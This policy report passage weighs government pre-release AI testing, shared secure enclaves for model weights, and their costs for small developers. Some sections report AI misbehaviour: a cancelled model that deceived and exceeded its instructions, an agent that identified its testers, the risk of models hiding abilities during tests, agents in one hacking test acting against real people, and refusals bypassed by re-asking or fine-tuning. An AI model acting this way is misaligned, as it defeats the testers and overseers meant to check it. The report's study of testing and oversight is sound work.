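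AISI's influence on the same launch is harder to judge. Thesis9 cites OpenAI's statement to the Guardian that AISI tested a pre-launch version, and that the company then launched with tighter safeguards against high-risk hacking requests and extra vetting for people who wanted wider access. AISI's hacking test ended four days before the launch, which left enough time to adjust a filter or restrict access, but hardly enough to retrain a large model and test it again. OpenAI had also given the model its own highest rating for hacking risk, "Critical", so it might have taken the same precautions without AISI. The institute's results supported that rating, which has some value because OpenAI was grading its own product.

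No government test is publicly known to have stopped or delayed a release. The best-known cancellation of 2026 was OpenAI's apparently unilateral decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Jackson 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The model had scored poorly on tests of whether it followed its developer's intentions. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Jackson approves of the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

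Government testers may have influenced other launches without the public knowing, because companies have little reason to announce that an official found a serious fault. Public evidence shows that their work has changed safeguards, but not that it has changed whether a model is released. Their work also helps people who don't build models. After Zero Energy, the National Cyber Security Centre told British organisations to reassess their defences, which it probably would not have done after a developer's private test.

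Alder might benefit more than OpenAI did. OpenAI has its own red teams and private testers, so AISI often checks work that someone has already done. Nobody at Alder has tried to break its safeguards, so testers would probably find basic faults in the first week. Alder's inexperience also means it would need more help fixing them, and neither AISI nor CAISI commits to fixing faults for developers.

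### Executive Order 14409

CAISI's agreements are no longer the only official route in the United States. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, created a separate process for models with advanced hacking abilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

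The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials, and a developer can ask for a decision while the model is still in development.

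If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other "trusted partners", which the government and the developer choose together. These partners would get the model early, partly so that they could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The public might have to wait longer than the partners. By comparison, SecureBio had GPT-6.2 Astra for 22 days before its public release.

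The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or official clearance of new models. It requires the framework to protect what developers hand over, with rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. But the order covers only hacking, so a model that could help make a biological weapon might fall below the threshold. It also complicates the division of work in Washington. The Commerce Department had already made CAISI industry's main contact for testing, but the June order put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of designing the new process and gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role.

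On 4 August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House had finished the framework on time. CBS News (2026) found on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, and it remained so in October. The tests and the threshold are classified. The order does not publicly define a covered model or give criteria for choosing trusted partners.

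Some secrecy is reasonable, because published test questions lose their value and a detailed description of the hacking tests might help an attacker. Those reasons don't apply to the rules for choosing partners, or to a general statement of what a developer has to provide. Without that information, Alder would have to ask the NSA whether its model was likely to qualify, how many engineers to set aside and whom it might have to serve first.

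The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether models meet it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch its errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. They do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers, though a second technical opinion would still be better than none.

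### What a clean result leaves open

If testers find nothing alarming in Alder's model, that result applies only to the version they tested, with the tools and budget they used. If Alder retrains the model the following week, it may have a new weakness. An update can also improve a model, as OpenAI's did with GPT-6.2 Astra, but SecureBio knew this only because it tested the model again.

A limited number of attempts can also miss a rare failure. Imagine that a red team makes 3,000 attempts to get past a safeguard and none succeeds. If each attempt really had a one-in-1,000 chance of success, independent of the others, the team would still draw a blank about 5% of the time:

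0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

At that rate, 100,000 attempts by the public would produce about 100 successes. This calculation understates the danger from real attackers, who learn from their failures and share what works.

Models may also behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them. In April 2026 AISI reported an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a closed environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. A model with the same skill might hide an ability during a test or avoid behaviour it would show elsewhere. AISI has studied ten ways to detect models that deliberately underperform. Realistic test environments would also help, but they carry risks. In one of AISI's hacking tests, agents took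 action against real people and organisations.

Testers have no accepted way to conclude from these results that a model is safe. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

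A good result on safeguards also applies only while the developer controls the model. If GPT-6.2 Astra were stolen, the relevant test would be the one AISI ran with safeguards disabled. Developers can try to make a model less dangerous if stolen by keeping harmful material out of its training data. In October 2026, AISI found this effective for protein models whose weights anyone can download, but further training could still restore some of the missing ability.

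## Which new developers could use these services, and do they get them?

Very few new developers get either service. There is no public record of a government testing a model from a company of Alder's size for dangerous abilities before release, and no government openly protects a new developer's weights. CAISI's five agreements are all with large companies. Among the developers AISI tests under memoranda, the Canadian company Cohere is the closest to a small one, and it was founded in 2019.

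### Britain and the United States

AISI has worked with at least one younger company, the voice developer ElevenLabs, but not in the way Alder would need. UK AISI's *Advancing AI voice security with ElevenLabs* describes joint research on whether people can tell an AI voice from a human one and how a speaker's apparent identity affects listeners' trust. ElevenLabs says the agreement lasts three years, and The Next Web's *The UK just signed an AI deal with ElevenLabs* reports that AISI has access to the company's most advanced voice models for these studies.

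The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026) extended the partnership in June. It is voluntary and not legally binding. Its security section covers the same research and includes no commitment to test models before launch. That research suits a voice company, since deception is one of the main risks of its product, but it wouldn't show whether Alder's language model could plan a cyber-attack. ElevenLabs was also a leader in its field when it signed.

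NIST's AITE, the easiest American programme to enter, wouldn't answer Alder's question either, because it measures performance rather than danger. It is open to anyone who accepts its rules. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, the first tasks cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and video. NIST protects submitted models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive material that isn't secret, but it publishes the results under the model's name, so a start-up can't keep a bad score private. The programme started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST tests submissions in the order they arrive (NIST, 2026).

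New developers can also join NIST's AI Consortium, which asks members for expertise, data, models or other resources to help develop ways of measuring AI. Alder could influence future tests by joining, but it would be giving staff time rather than receiving a service.

Alder would have to seek a test of dangerous abilities from CAISI or under the framework that followed the June 2026 executive order. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but defines neither condition clearly. It excludes open models, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that companies working with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model anyway. The exclusion spares them a possible delay, but some fear customers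 will prefer closed models that look government-approved.

Fortune (2026) reported that some smaller companies attended the White House meeting on the framework in August, but there is no sign that any of them has since had a model tested. The terms could also be hard on a small company. Submitted models would reportedly stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access. Alder has only one promising model, so losing normal use of it for up to 30 days could stop most of the company's work.

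### South Korea, Japan and Singapore

South Korea comes closest to combining public computing with public testing. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to build Korean general-purpose models, and The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* lists five that lost. The Korea Times (2025) put the government's support at around 200 billion won ($136 million). Most of the winners came from large groups such as LG and SK Telecom, but one, Upstage, was a start-up.

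The government planned to drop one team every six months. *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that a public agency, the National Information Society Agency, tested the models in the first round on benchmarks that covered reliability, safety, mathematics and reasoning. In the second round, only five points separated first place from fourth, and Money Today (2026) reports that users' ratings decided the outcome. Safety was therefore one of many scores, and the result depended more on how useful people found the models.

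South Korea's AI Safety Institute also tests models, but not as a condition of this support. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) describes the first test of a domestic model, Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5. Kanana scored higher on safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, which were more than a year old. Kakao was one of the five losers in the computing contest, so the first published safety test covered a model from outside the programme.

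By August 2026 the institute had evaluated 42 models, none of them before release. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) found that the country had no legal or institutional channel for receiving a model in advance. Yet officials had given teams credit for their open-source policies when choosing which ones to support. So the government was encouraging companies to publish weights, which they can't take back, without offering the testing that should happen before release.

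Japan subsidises developers' computing through a programme called GENIAC. Slides from AIST (2025), a national research institute, show that small companies and start-ups get fixed-amount grants, while large companies get half their costs. The eligible costs included charges for Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so a recipient's weights could be stored with a commercial provider. GENIAC (2026) reports that 18 supported companies attended an event in May 2025. A company like Alder could more realistically get computing this way than through the Korean contest, but there is no sign that the grants come with a safety test.

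The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) focuses on evaluation methods, standards and coordination. Japan's Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* describes a plan to try models from five domestic developers in government work. Such a trial could bring a newcomer its first large customer, but officials would be judging whether the models are useful to them rather than whether a criminal could misuse them.

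There is little evidence on Singapore. Money Today quotes the Korean science ministry as saying that Singapore's government had published no evaluations of commercial models. The ministry also counted only two from Britain, both joint projects with the United States, although AISI had by then published its own tests of open models. The ministry's count is therefore unreliable, and Singapore may also have tested models without publishing the results.

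### Why testers start with the largest developers

UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says its work on safeguards is meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and help leading developers strengthen their systems. Both are reasons to focus on the most capable models. A dangerous ability usually appears first in a leading company's model, so testing that model gives the earliest warning. Far more people also use that model, so repairing one of its safeguards blocks more misuse.

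Staff are also scarce. AISI tested just over 30 models in its first two years, or about 15 a year. If every test took the same effort, four places a year for newcomers would use more than a quarter of that capacity. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls technical staff AISI's most critical asset and warns against overstretching them. AISI also can't compel anyone to share a model, so it depends on the leading developers' goodwill, which gives it a reason to spend its time on work they value.

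The main argument for reserving places for new developers is that an official test would probably find more at Alder than at OpenAI, which already has its own testers. When free tests go only to the largest companies, those companies also get a public service and some public credibility that their smaller competitors don't.

Newcomers could benefit from less than a full test. Most small developers' models probably can't do anything dangerous that older models can't, and a short automated test could confirm this. Testers could then reserve full tests for the leading developers and the few newcomers with worrying results. If a short test took a twentieth of the effort of a full one, AISI could screen 20 newcomers with the effort needed to test one frontier model.

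### Open and closed entrants

Alder's needs depend heavily on whether it plans to publish its weights. If it keeps them closed, it needs protection for as long as the model is valuable or dangerous. It also needs testing, though it can still fix faults after launch.

If Alder publishes its model's weights, it needs the enclave only until release day, and the test before release is its last chance to find and fix problems. The model's training to refuse harmful requests would still have some effect, but UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that anyone with the weights can often reverse it. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, refused a hacking task, AISI's testers only had to ask again a few times.

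A thorough test of an open model should include that kind of tampering. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes "malicious fine-tuning" of OpenAI's gpt-oss, in which researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible at biological threats and hacking. Even then it did worse than o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model. Few start-ups have the staff or computing power to repeat such an experiment, so government testers could help open developers most by running it for them.

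If testers found that Alder's model gave real help with a biological weapon, Alder would have to keep the weights private, perhaps for years, and would now need an enclave. A government that offered open developers only testing could leave one of them with a model too dangerous to publish and no way to protect it.

The danger of an open release depends partly on what people can already download. AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

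This estimate fits the best open model better than open models in general. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that hadn't been among the best at hacking. AISI warns that it tested only hacking and probably underestimated open models slightly, because it didn't optimise its methods for them. The estimate also doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jump that closed ones made in April 2026.

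The next leading open model was still well behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the two governments' tests of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On average, it reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, only three months after a closed model first did so, but the best closed models finished in six or seven out of ten. The gap is therefore smaller when measured by a model's first success than by how reliably it succeeds.

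Kimi K3 is also the closest public example of an official test before an open release. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The governments published their findings on 23 July, which left four days for changes, very little time to fix anything serious. The model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting the attacks.

It makes sense to compare an applicant that plans to publish its model with the best open model already available. If Alder's model were weaker than Kimi K3 in every dangerous subject, publishing it would give attackers little that they didn't already have. If it were stronger, publishing it would give them a new ability that no one could ever take back. A threshold based on the state of the art would miss that release if the best closed models were months ahead of Alder's.

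### Ten applicants for three places

Suppose a government can test three models this quarter and ten companies apply. The last column of the table below shows the harm to the public that a test would prevent. The figures are invented, and real officials would not know the values in that column in advance. Oak and Maple are established developers with their own testers. Beech is about to publish a strong model and has no testers.

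| Applicant | Weights | Place in queue | Capability score | Most it would pay | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak (established) | Closed | 3 | 95 | $5m | $20m |
| Maple (established) | Closed | 1 | 90 | $4m | $15m |
| Pine | Closed | 5 | 80 | $2m | $25m |
| Beech | Open | 8 | 78 | $0.1m | $60m |
| Alder | Closed | 6 | 70 | $0.2m | $30m |
| Cedar | Open | 9 | 60 | Nothing | $20m |
| Elm (rich investors) | Closed | 4 | 50 | $3m | $5m |
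| Fir | Closed | 2 | 40 | $0.5m | $3m |
| Hazel | Open | 7 | 35 | $0.1m | $1m |
| Larch | Closed | 10 | 30 | $0.3m | $1m |

Four simple rules give these results:

| Rule | Who gets the places | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Maple, Fir, Oak | $38m |
| Capability score above 75, highest first | Oak, Maple, Pine | $60m |
| Lottery | Any three, including 2.4 newcomers on average | $54m on average |
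| Fee of $2.5 million | Oak, Maple, Elm | $40m |

If officials could know the figures in the last column in advance, they would choose Beech, Alder and Pine and prevent $115 million of harm. None of the rules prevents nearly that much, and only the lottery gives Alder or Beech any chance of being chosen. But this result depends on assuming that official tests add little to what the established companies already do themselves. If testing Oak and Maple prevented $80 million of harm each, the capability rule would prevent $185 million and the lottery only about $92 million.

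A first-come, first-served system, which NIST uses for AITE, favors companies with staff who watch for announcements. Maple could apply early for an unfinished model and hold the place until the model is ready. Officials could prevent this by accepting only finished models and limiting each company to one place at a time.

The capability rule requires a quick test to decide which developers get a longer one, and a quick test with a small token budget can badly underestimate a model. A company that wanted to avoid the delay of the longer test could also submit a weak early version of its model. According to Nolan, American officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, which makes this harder. Where a test brings prestige, companies have an incentive to make their models look more capable and may train them on the screening questions.

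The lottery is easy to run and hard to bias, but a company can improve its odds by entering more than once. If Oak entered three versions of its model, there would be 12 entries, and its chance of winning at least one place would rise from 30% to 62%. Every other company's chance would fall to 25%. The lottery also gives Larch, whose model is almost harmless, the same chance as Beech.

A fee discourages frivolous applications but favors developers with more money. One developer might pay mainly to tell customers that the government had tested its model, and another could buy extra places to keep competitors waiting. If small companies got a discount, a large one could apply through a small subsidiary.

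The government could instead use a mixed rule that gives two places to the companies with the highest scores and reserves the third for the strongest newcomer about to publish its weights. In this example, Oak, Maple and Beech would get the places. That would prevent $95 million of harm with the original figures and $220 million if tests of the established companies were worth $80 million each, more than under the capability rule in both cases. The mixed rule works because Beech's release is irreversible, and an official can see that without knowing the last column. A company might pretend that it planned to publish, so the government could charge the full cost of the test to any company that won the reserved place and kept its weights closed.

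Places in an enclave would need stricter rules than testing, because a test takes weeks but a closed developer might stay for years. Under first come, first served, the first three tenants could fill the building before Alder had a model worth protecting. Fixed terms would help, with renewal only for tenants whose models were still more dangerous than any freely downloadable model. An open developer would normally give up its place on the day it released its model.

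## Is shared government provision cheaper than the alternatives?

A shared enclave saves money only if enough companies move in to spread the cost of the building. Testing is easier to share, since one set of tests can serve many developers. In either case a private company, an industry group or a research centre might do much of the work instead of a ministry.

### How many tenants make sharing worthwhile

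Suppose that n companies all want the same level of protection. Alone, each pays a fixed cost F for its own secure site and a running cost r, so together they pay

n(F + r)

In a shared facility, S is the fixed cost of whatever the tenants have in common, such as the outer walls, power supply and monitoring centre. Each tenant still has the running cost r, plus a cost t for moving in and being kept apart from the others. The total is

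S + n(r + t)

The running costs cancel out, so sharing is cheaper when

n > S/(F − t)

For illustration, suppose F is $400 million, S is $900 million and t is $50 million. The threshold S/(F − t) is then 900/350, or about 2.6, so sharing is cheaper with three or more tenants.

| Tenants | Separate sites | Shared site | Saving from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400m | $950m | –$550m |
| 2 | $800m | $1,000m | –$200m |
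| 3 | $1,200m | $1,050m | $150m |
| 5 | $2,000m | $1,150m | $850m |
| 10 | $4,000m | $1,400m | $2,600m |

The comparison depends heavily on the cost of separating tenants. The SL5 draft leaves open whether every enclave needs its own building. If so, t might be $300 million, and sharing would only break even with nine tenants. But the formula omits savings on staff. Each shielded room staffed around the clock needs nine employees, so five separate sites would need at least 45. Tenants that could safely share a room would need far fewer.

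### Real costs of secure rooms and approvals

The most detailed public prices are for SCIFs, the accredited rooms for classified work. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) gives about $500 per square foot for larger rooms and often more than $1,000 for small or complex ones. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a range of $350 to $1,000. Adamo Security's *The top factors and applications that increase the price*, a vendor's guide, explains that halving a room's size doesn't halve its price because a room of any size needs a design, an alarm system, access control and a special door.

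At Plante Moran's prices, ten companies that each built a 1,000-square-foot room would pay about $10 million in total, while one 10,000-square-foot room would cost about $5 million. Sharing halves the cost, but $5 million is very little compared with the cost of an AI data centre. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, finds that computing equipment makes up the large majority of a data centre's capital cost. Tenants that can't safely share chips each need their own, so F and S should exclude chips.

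Larger government facilities are a closer comparison. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts the cost of building a standard Energy Department supercomputing facility at $400 million to $600 million. That range makes $900 million believable for a much more secure site, but doesn't confirm the figure.

Security approval is another cost that companies could share. The US government's FedRAMP programme checks a cloud service once so that many agencies can use it. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) collected cost estimates from eight cloud companies. These ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million per approval and totalled $12.4 million. The agencies that sponsored approvals mostly estimated their own costs at $69,000 to $400,000 each.

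These estimates are hard to compare. One company reported $367,000 but counted only its outside assessor, while a small business reported $3 million for the assessor, staff, contractors and changes to its systems. The White House budget office had not told agencies which costs to track, so more than a decade after the programme began, it couldn't tell whether sharing approvals was reducing costs. A government that opened an enclave could avoid this by recording each tenant's costs in the same way from the first day.

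Some cloud companies also had trouble finding agencies to sponsor them for FedRAMP approval. Four companies, two of them small, told GAO that agencies wanted to use their services but did not want to pay for the approval. The first agency to sponsor a service bears a cost that later users avoid, so each agency has a reason to wait. Ministries that might host AI developers could also wait for one another unless one of them had the job and the budget.

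Moving into an approved facility doesn't remove most of a tenant's own work, either. Coalfire, which sells security assessments, estimates in *Securealities* that a company building on an already approved cloud may inherit 20% to 30% or more of the controls it needs. If a tenant saved only that share of the $400 million, it would still spend $280 million to $320 million (t), and sharing would need eight to twelve tenants to be cheaper. A fully managed enclave should save each tenant more, because its host would also supply guards, vetting and monitoring. Coalfire's estimate is also a share of the number of controls, not of their cost, and some controls cost far more than others.

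Delay could cost more than any of these approvals. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that each year of delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its lifetime, mainly because the owner earns revenue later. If a shared site of that size opened a year later than private ones would have, the loss would equal about two-thirds of the $850 million that five tenants save. A two-year delay would cost more than they save. The estimate is for a heavily used commercial facility, so a half-empty enclave would lose less, but comparing only construction costs would still leave out this loss.

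### What newcomers would really buy

The main objection to the model is that most newcomers would never buy either of the options it compares. Alder wouldn't spend $400 million on its own SL5 site. In the earlier example, it did best by spending $10.8 million on security and accepting a 16% chance of theft. Five companies like it would spend $54 million in total, while the shared site would cost $1.15 billion.

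The shared site costs $230 million per company, compared with $400 million for the same protection provided separately. Total spending still rises by about $1.1 billion, and public spending rises by the full $1.15 billion if the service is free to tenants. Separate provision would cost $2 billion in total, but it would be wrong to count the $850 million difference as money saved, because nobody would have spent that $2 billion without the facility.

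Whether the extra cost of about $219 million per company is justified depends on the harm it prevents. Even if the enclave removed the 16% risk completely, a theft would have to do about $1.4 billion of harm to justify that sum. In the example, stealing Alder's model did $900 million of harm, including Alder's own loss. Running costs weaken the case further. They no longer cancel out, because a company with ordinary security doesn't pay for an SL5 site's guards and inspections.

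Turnover lowers the cost per company considerably. A tenant can leave once its model is no more dangerous than those people can freely download. If that takes two years and the building lasts ten, five places would serve 25 companies at $86 million each, again before running costs. That cost would be justified for a company if the theft of its model would do at least about $480 million of harm, and Alder would meet that threshold.

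SL5 is worth its price only for unusually dangerous models, but a facility that accepts only those may struggle to find three tenants. Admitting ordinary models would fill the facility without preventing much harm. A small SL5 site for emergencies, with cheaper SL3 help for everyone else, might therefore be better value than a large site for all new developers. The small site would probably look expensive per tenant, because it would have to stay ready even when few developers needed it.

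### Sharing the tests

Testing has a different cost structure. Let M be the cost of developing a set of tests, q the cost of experts and computing for each model, and c the cost of giving outsiders access to the model. In total, n companies pay n(M + q) if they work separately and M + n(q + c) if they share. Shared testing has no equivalent of the extra-large building, because a test doesn't have to be bigger to serve a second company.

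For example, let M be $10 million, q $1 million and c $200,000. Ten companies would pay $110 million separately and $22 million together. With these invented figures, sharing saves money as soon as there are two companies, because the tests are expensive to build but cheap to reuse. AISI's Zero Energy range, for instance, took months to build, but a typical successful run cost only a few hundred dollars.

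Most of the $22 million would still go on work that somebody has to repeat for each model. Specialists must adapt the tests, read the transcripts and try new ways around the safeguards. Computing can also be expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used $400,000 worth of tokens to investigate a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI paid for the tokens. An ordinary test before release could cost much less, but ten companies would still need ten times the computing of one.

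The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a larger CAISI that would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, compared with CAISI's $10 million. The larger centre would have 80 to 150 technical staff and a secure computing cluster, perhaps with only 128 to 512 advanced chips. By comparison, Meta used 16,000 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B.

The cluster would be small but would need SL5 protection, because some tests require the weights themselves and others use secrets such as nuclear weapons data. Under the proposal, those tests would run in an isolated core, and less sensitive ones would run on the Energy Department's computers. According to the proposal, the centre would need a secure enough cluster to hold developers' weights without an unacceptable risk of theft.

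If the government spread the set-up cost over five years, the centre would cost about $98 million to $210 million a year.

| Models tested a year | Average cost per model |
|---|---|
| 15 (roughly AISI's pace in its first two years) | $6.5m to $14m |
| 50 | $2m to $4.2m |

These averages overstate the price of a test, since the centre would also do research and warn the president about emergencies. The decision whether to serve Alder should also depend on the added cost rather than the average. If the federal government builds the centre to examine the leading developers' models, adding Alder costs only the extra staff time and computing. Five specialists working for four weeks, at $300,000 a year each, would cost about $120,000. Even with $400,000 of computing, the total would be little more than $500,000. Adding Alder would cost more if the centre were full, because its test would displace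 another developer's test.

### Who else could provide it

Companies already sell some of what a shared enclave would need. The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026) describes a plan by CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos to offer a cloud for training and running models inside accredited data centres. CoreWeave, which rents chips to leading AI developers, would supply the computing platform, and Leidos would handle accreditation, secure design and cyber operations. But the customers would be American intelligence and defence agencies, and the two companies had not signed definitive agreements as of July 2026.

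The constraint is the number of racks that can legally stand in an accredited building, not capital or chips. CoreWeave, for example, had more than a gigawatt of active power early in 2026 and over $2 billion in revenue in a single quarter. CSCI's *Secure Facilities as a Service (SFaaS)* advertises ready-made accredited rooms in six to eight months, which it says is about half the time traditional government construction takes. So private firms can build and run shared secure space, perhaps faster than a ministry could.

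Companies that share a government facility still need government permission if their work is classified. *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors* (Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) explains the rules for about 50 mobile secure rooms that the Pentagon plans to place around the country. A government agency or a cleared contractor must first sponsor the company. Officials then examine its structure, managers and any foreign ownership. A cleared company could use a mobile room without building its own, but in September it was unclear whether companies would have to pay.

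An enclave for Alder's commercial model might not have to hold classified material, so a private operator could avoid some of these rules, but it would still need enough tenants who could pay. To recover $1.15 billion from five tenants, it would have to charge each $230 million, which Alder doesn't have. Private operation might lower the cost, but the government would still have to pay most of the rent. The government could also guarantee to pay the operator for empty places. If only two of the five tenants arrived, that guarantee would cost $540 million, which is a good reason to sign up tenants before building.

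An industry consortium could pool money without a state-owned site, but the leading developers would have little reason to join, because they have their own facilities and would be paying to protect competitors. They might still contribute if they feared that the theft of one newcomer's model would lead to strict rules for everyone. Mitch and colleagues rate an industry-led certification scheme medium-low for both security and likely compliance, and their case studies suggest why. For years some American electricity companies didn't fully follow their industry's voluntary standards, and the industry body asked Congress for the enforcement powers it received in 2005. In the payment card industry, some approved scanners missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses still got certificates.

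A consortium works better for testing than for weight security, because members can share the cost of tests without sharing a building. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that an independent non-profit run a fund for outside assessors. This would ease the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool their money. Assessors would need good security of their own and a record of finding weaknesses.

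A government could also give Alder a voucher to spend on a private evaluator. At the $500,000 estimated above, ten vouchers would cost about $5 million a year, far less than even the cheapest version of the larger CAISI. The real price would be higher, because each evaluator has to recover the cost of developing its tests and protecting its systems. METR, a non-profit, sought about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026, according to its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025). In total, that is more than CAISI had in mid-2025. METR also increased its security spending after attackers stole a key to public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information (METR, 2026).

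Another problem with vouchers is that Alder, if it chooses the evaluator, may prefer one with a reputation for easy tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal body accredit auditors and assign them to developers. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Stan reports that California passed a bill to certify private verifiers by 2028. Vouchers there could eventually rely on an official list.

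Research centres that work mainly for the government are another option. The Federation of American Scientists has suggested using existing defence centres as assessors under the June executive order. These could start sooner than a new centre, which has recently taken about 18 months to set up. The Federation's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* estimates that a small new centre for the Commerce Department would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Its example of a larger centre is the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million.

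The advantage of these centres is recruitment rather than price. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most federal employees, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. A research centre can pay more than a ministry, so it may cost more per person. It could still be cheaper per useful test if the ministry couldn't hire anyone good enough to do the work.

The state therefore has to supply only a few parts of the package. Only officials can grant clearances, accredit rooms for classified work, share secret intelligence about attackers, or let testers use nuclear weapons data. Mitch and colleagues also suggest that the government offer AI developers its own penetration testing and staff vetting. Contractors can provide the building, chips, guards and most of the testing. For Alder, the cheapest workable arrangement is probably a private or research-centre host, with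 vetting and intelligence from the government and a place in the queue at a test centre that the government needs anyway.

### Taxes or fees

All of these arrangements leave open who should pay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that governments shouldn't spend scarce public money subsidising data centres, because the industry is lucrative. The largest American technology companies are spending about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. Even the most expensive version of the larger CAISI, at $210 million a year, would cost about 0.03% of that. But Alder isn't lucrative, and most of the benefit of protecting its model goes to people who will never buy anything from it.

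Drug regulation offers a precedent for fees. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged companies that apply to sell new medicines. In return, it agreed to targets for review times, and it used the money to hire reviewers. GAO reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Fees can pay for faster reviews when a staff shortage is causing the delay.

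The targets may have reduced safety. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that medicines the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the data. If the finding is right, the danger comes from the deadline that the industry got in exchange for its money. Tax-funded testers could face the same danger if they have to finish before a launch, as AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

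The FDA's system also has protections that an AI fee could copy. A company pays when it applies, so the payment doesn't depend on approval. The FDA can collect the fees only if Congress keeps up funding for drug reviews, which makes it harder to replace taxes with industry money. In the 2026 fiscal year, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million, but a company with fewer than 500 employees could get it waived on its first application. Alder would need a similar waiver, because $4.7 million would pay for nine tests at the price estimated above.

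A drug company has to pay for FDA review because it can't sell a new medicine without approval, but Alder can launch without a test, and a fee would give it another reason to do so. Even the largest developers could refuse to pay. If the five that have agreements with CAISI shared the cost of the larger centre equally, each would pay $20 million to $42 million a year, and one that disliked its results could stop paying and remove a fifth of the budget. The Federation of American Scientists' plan for a clearinghouse has the same weakness, because its industry fee is optional.

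Tax funding doesn't guarantee independence either. The Federation of American Scientists describes CAISI's funding as precarious and warns in its clearinghouse proposal that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan pressure. A compulsory annual levy on large developers would be safer than a voluntary fee or yearly appropriations, if Congress set the rate by law and companies owed it whether or not anyone tested their models. The levy would pay for the test centre and newcomers' tests.

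A levy of that size wouldn't cover a $1.15 billion enclave, so taxpayers would have to fund most of the hosting. They could recover some of the money through deferred rent. Alder would pay nothing when it moved in, then a small share of its revenue once revenue passed a set level. If Alder failed, the public would bear the cost, as it would with a grant.

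## What dependence does it create?

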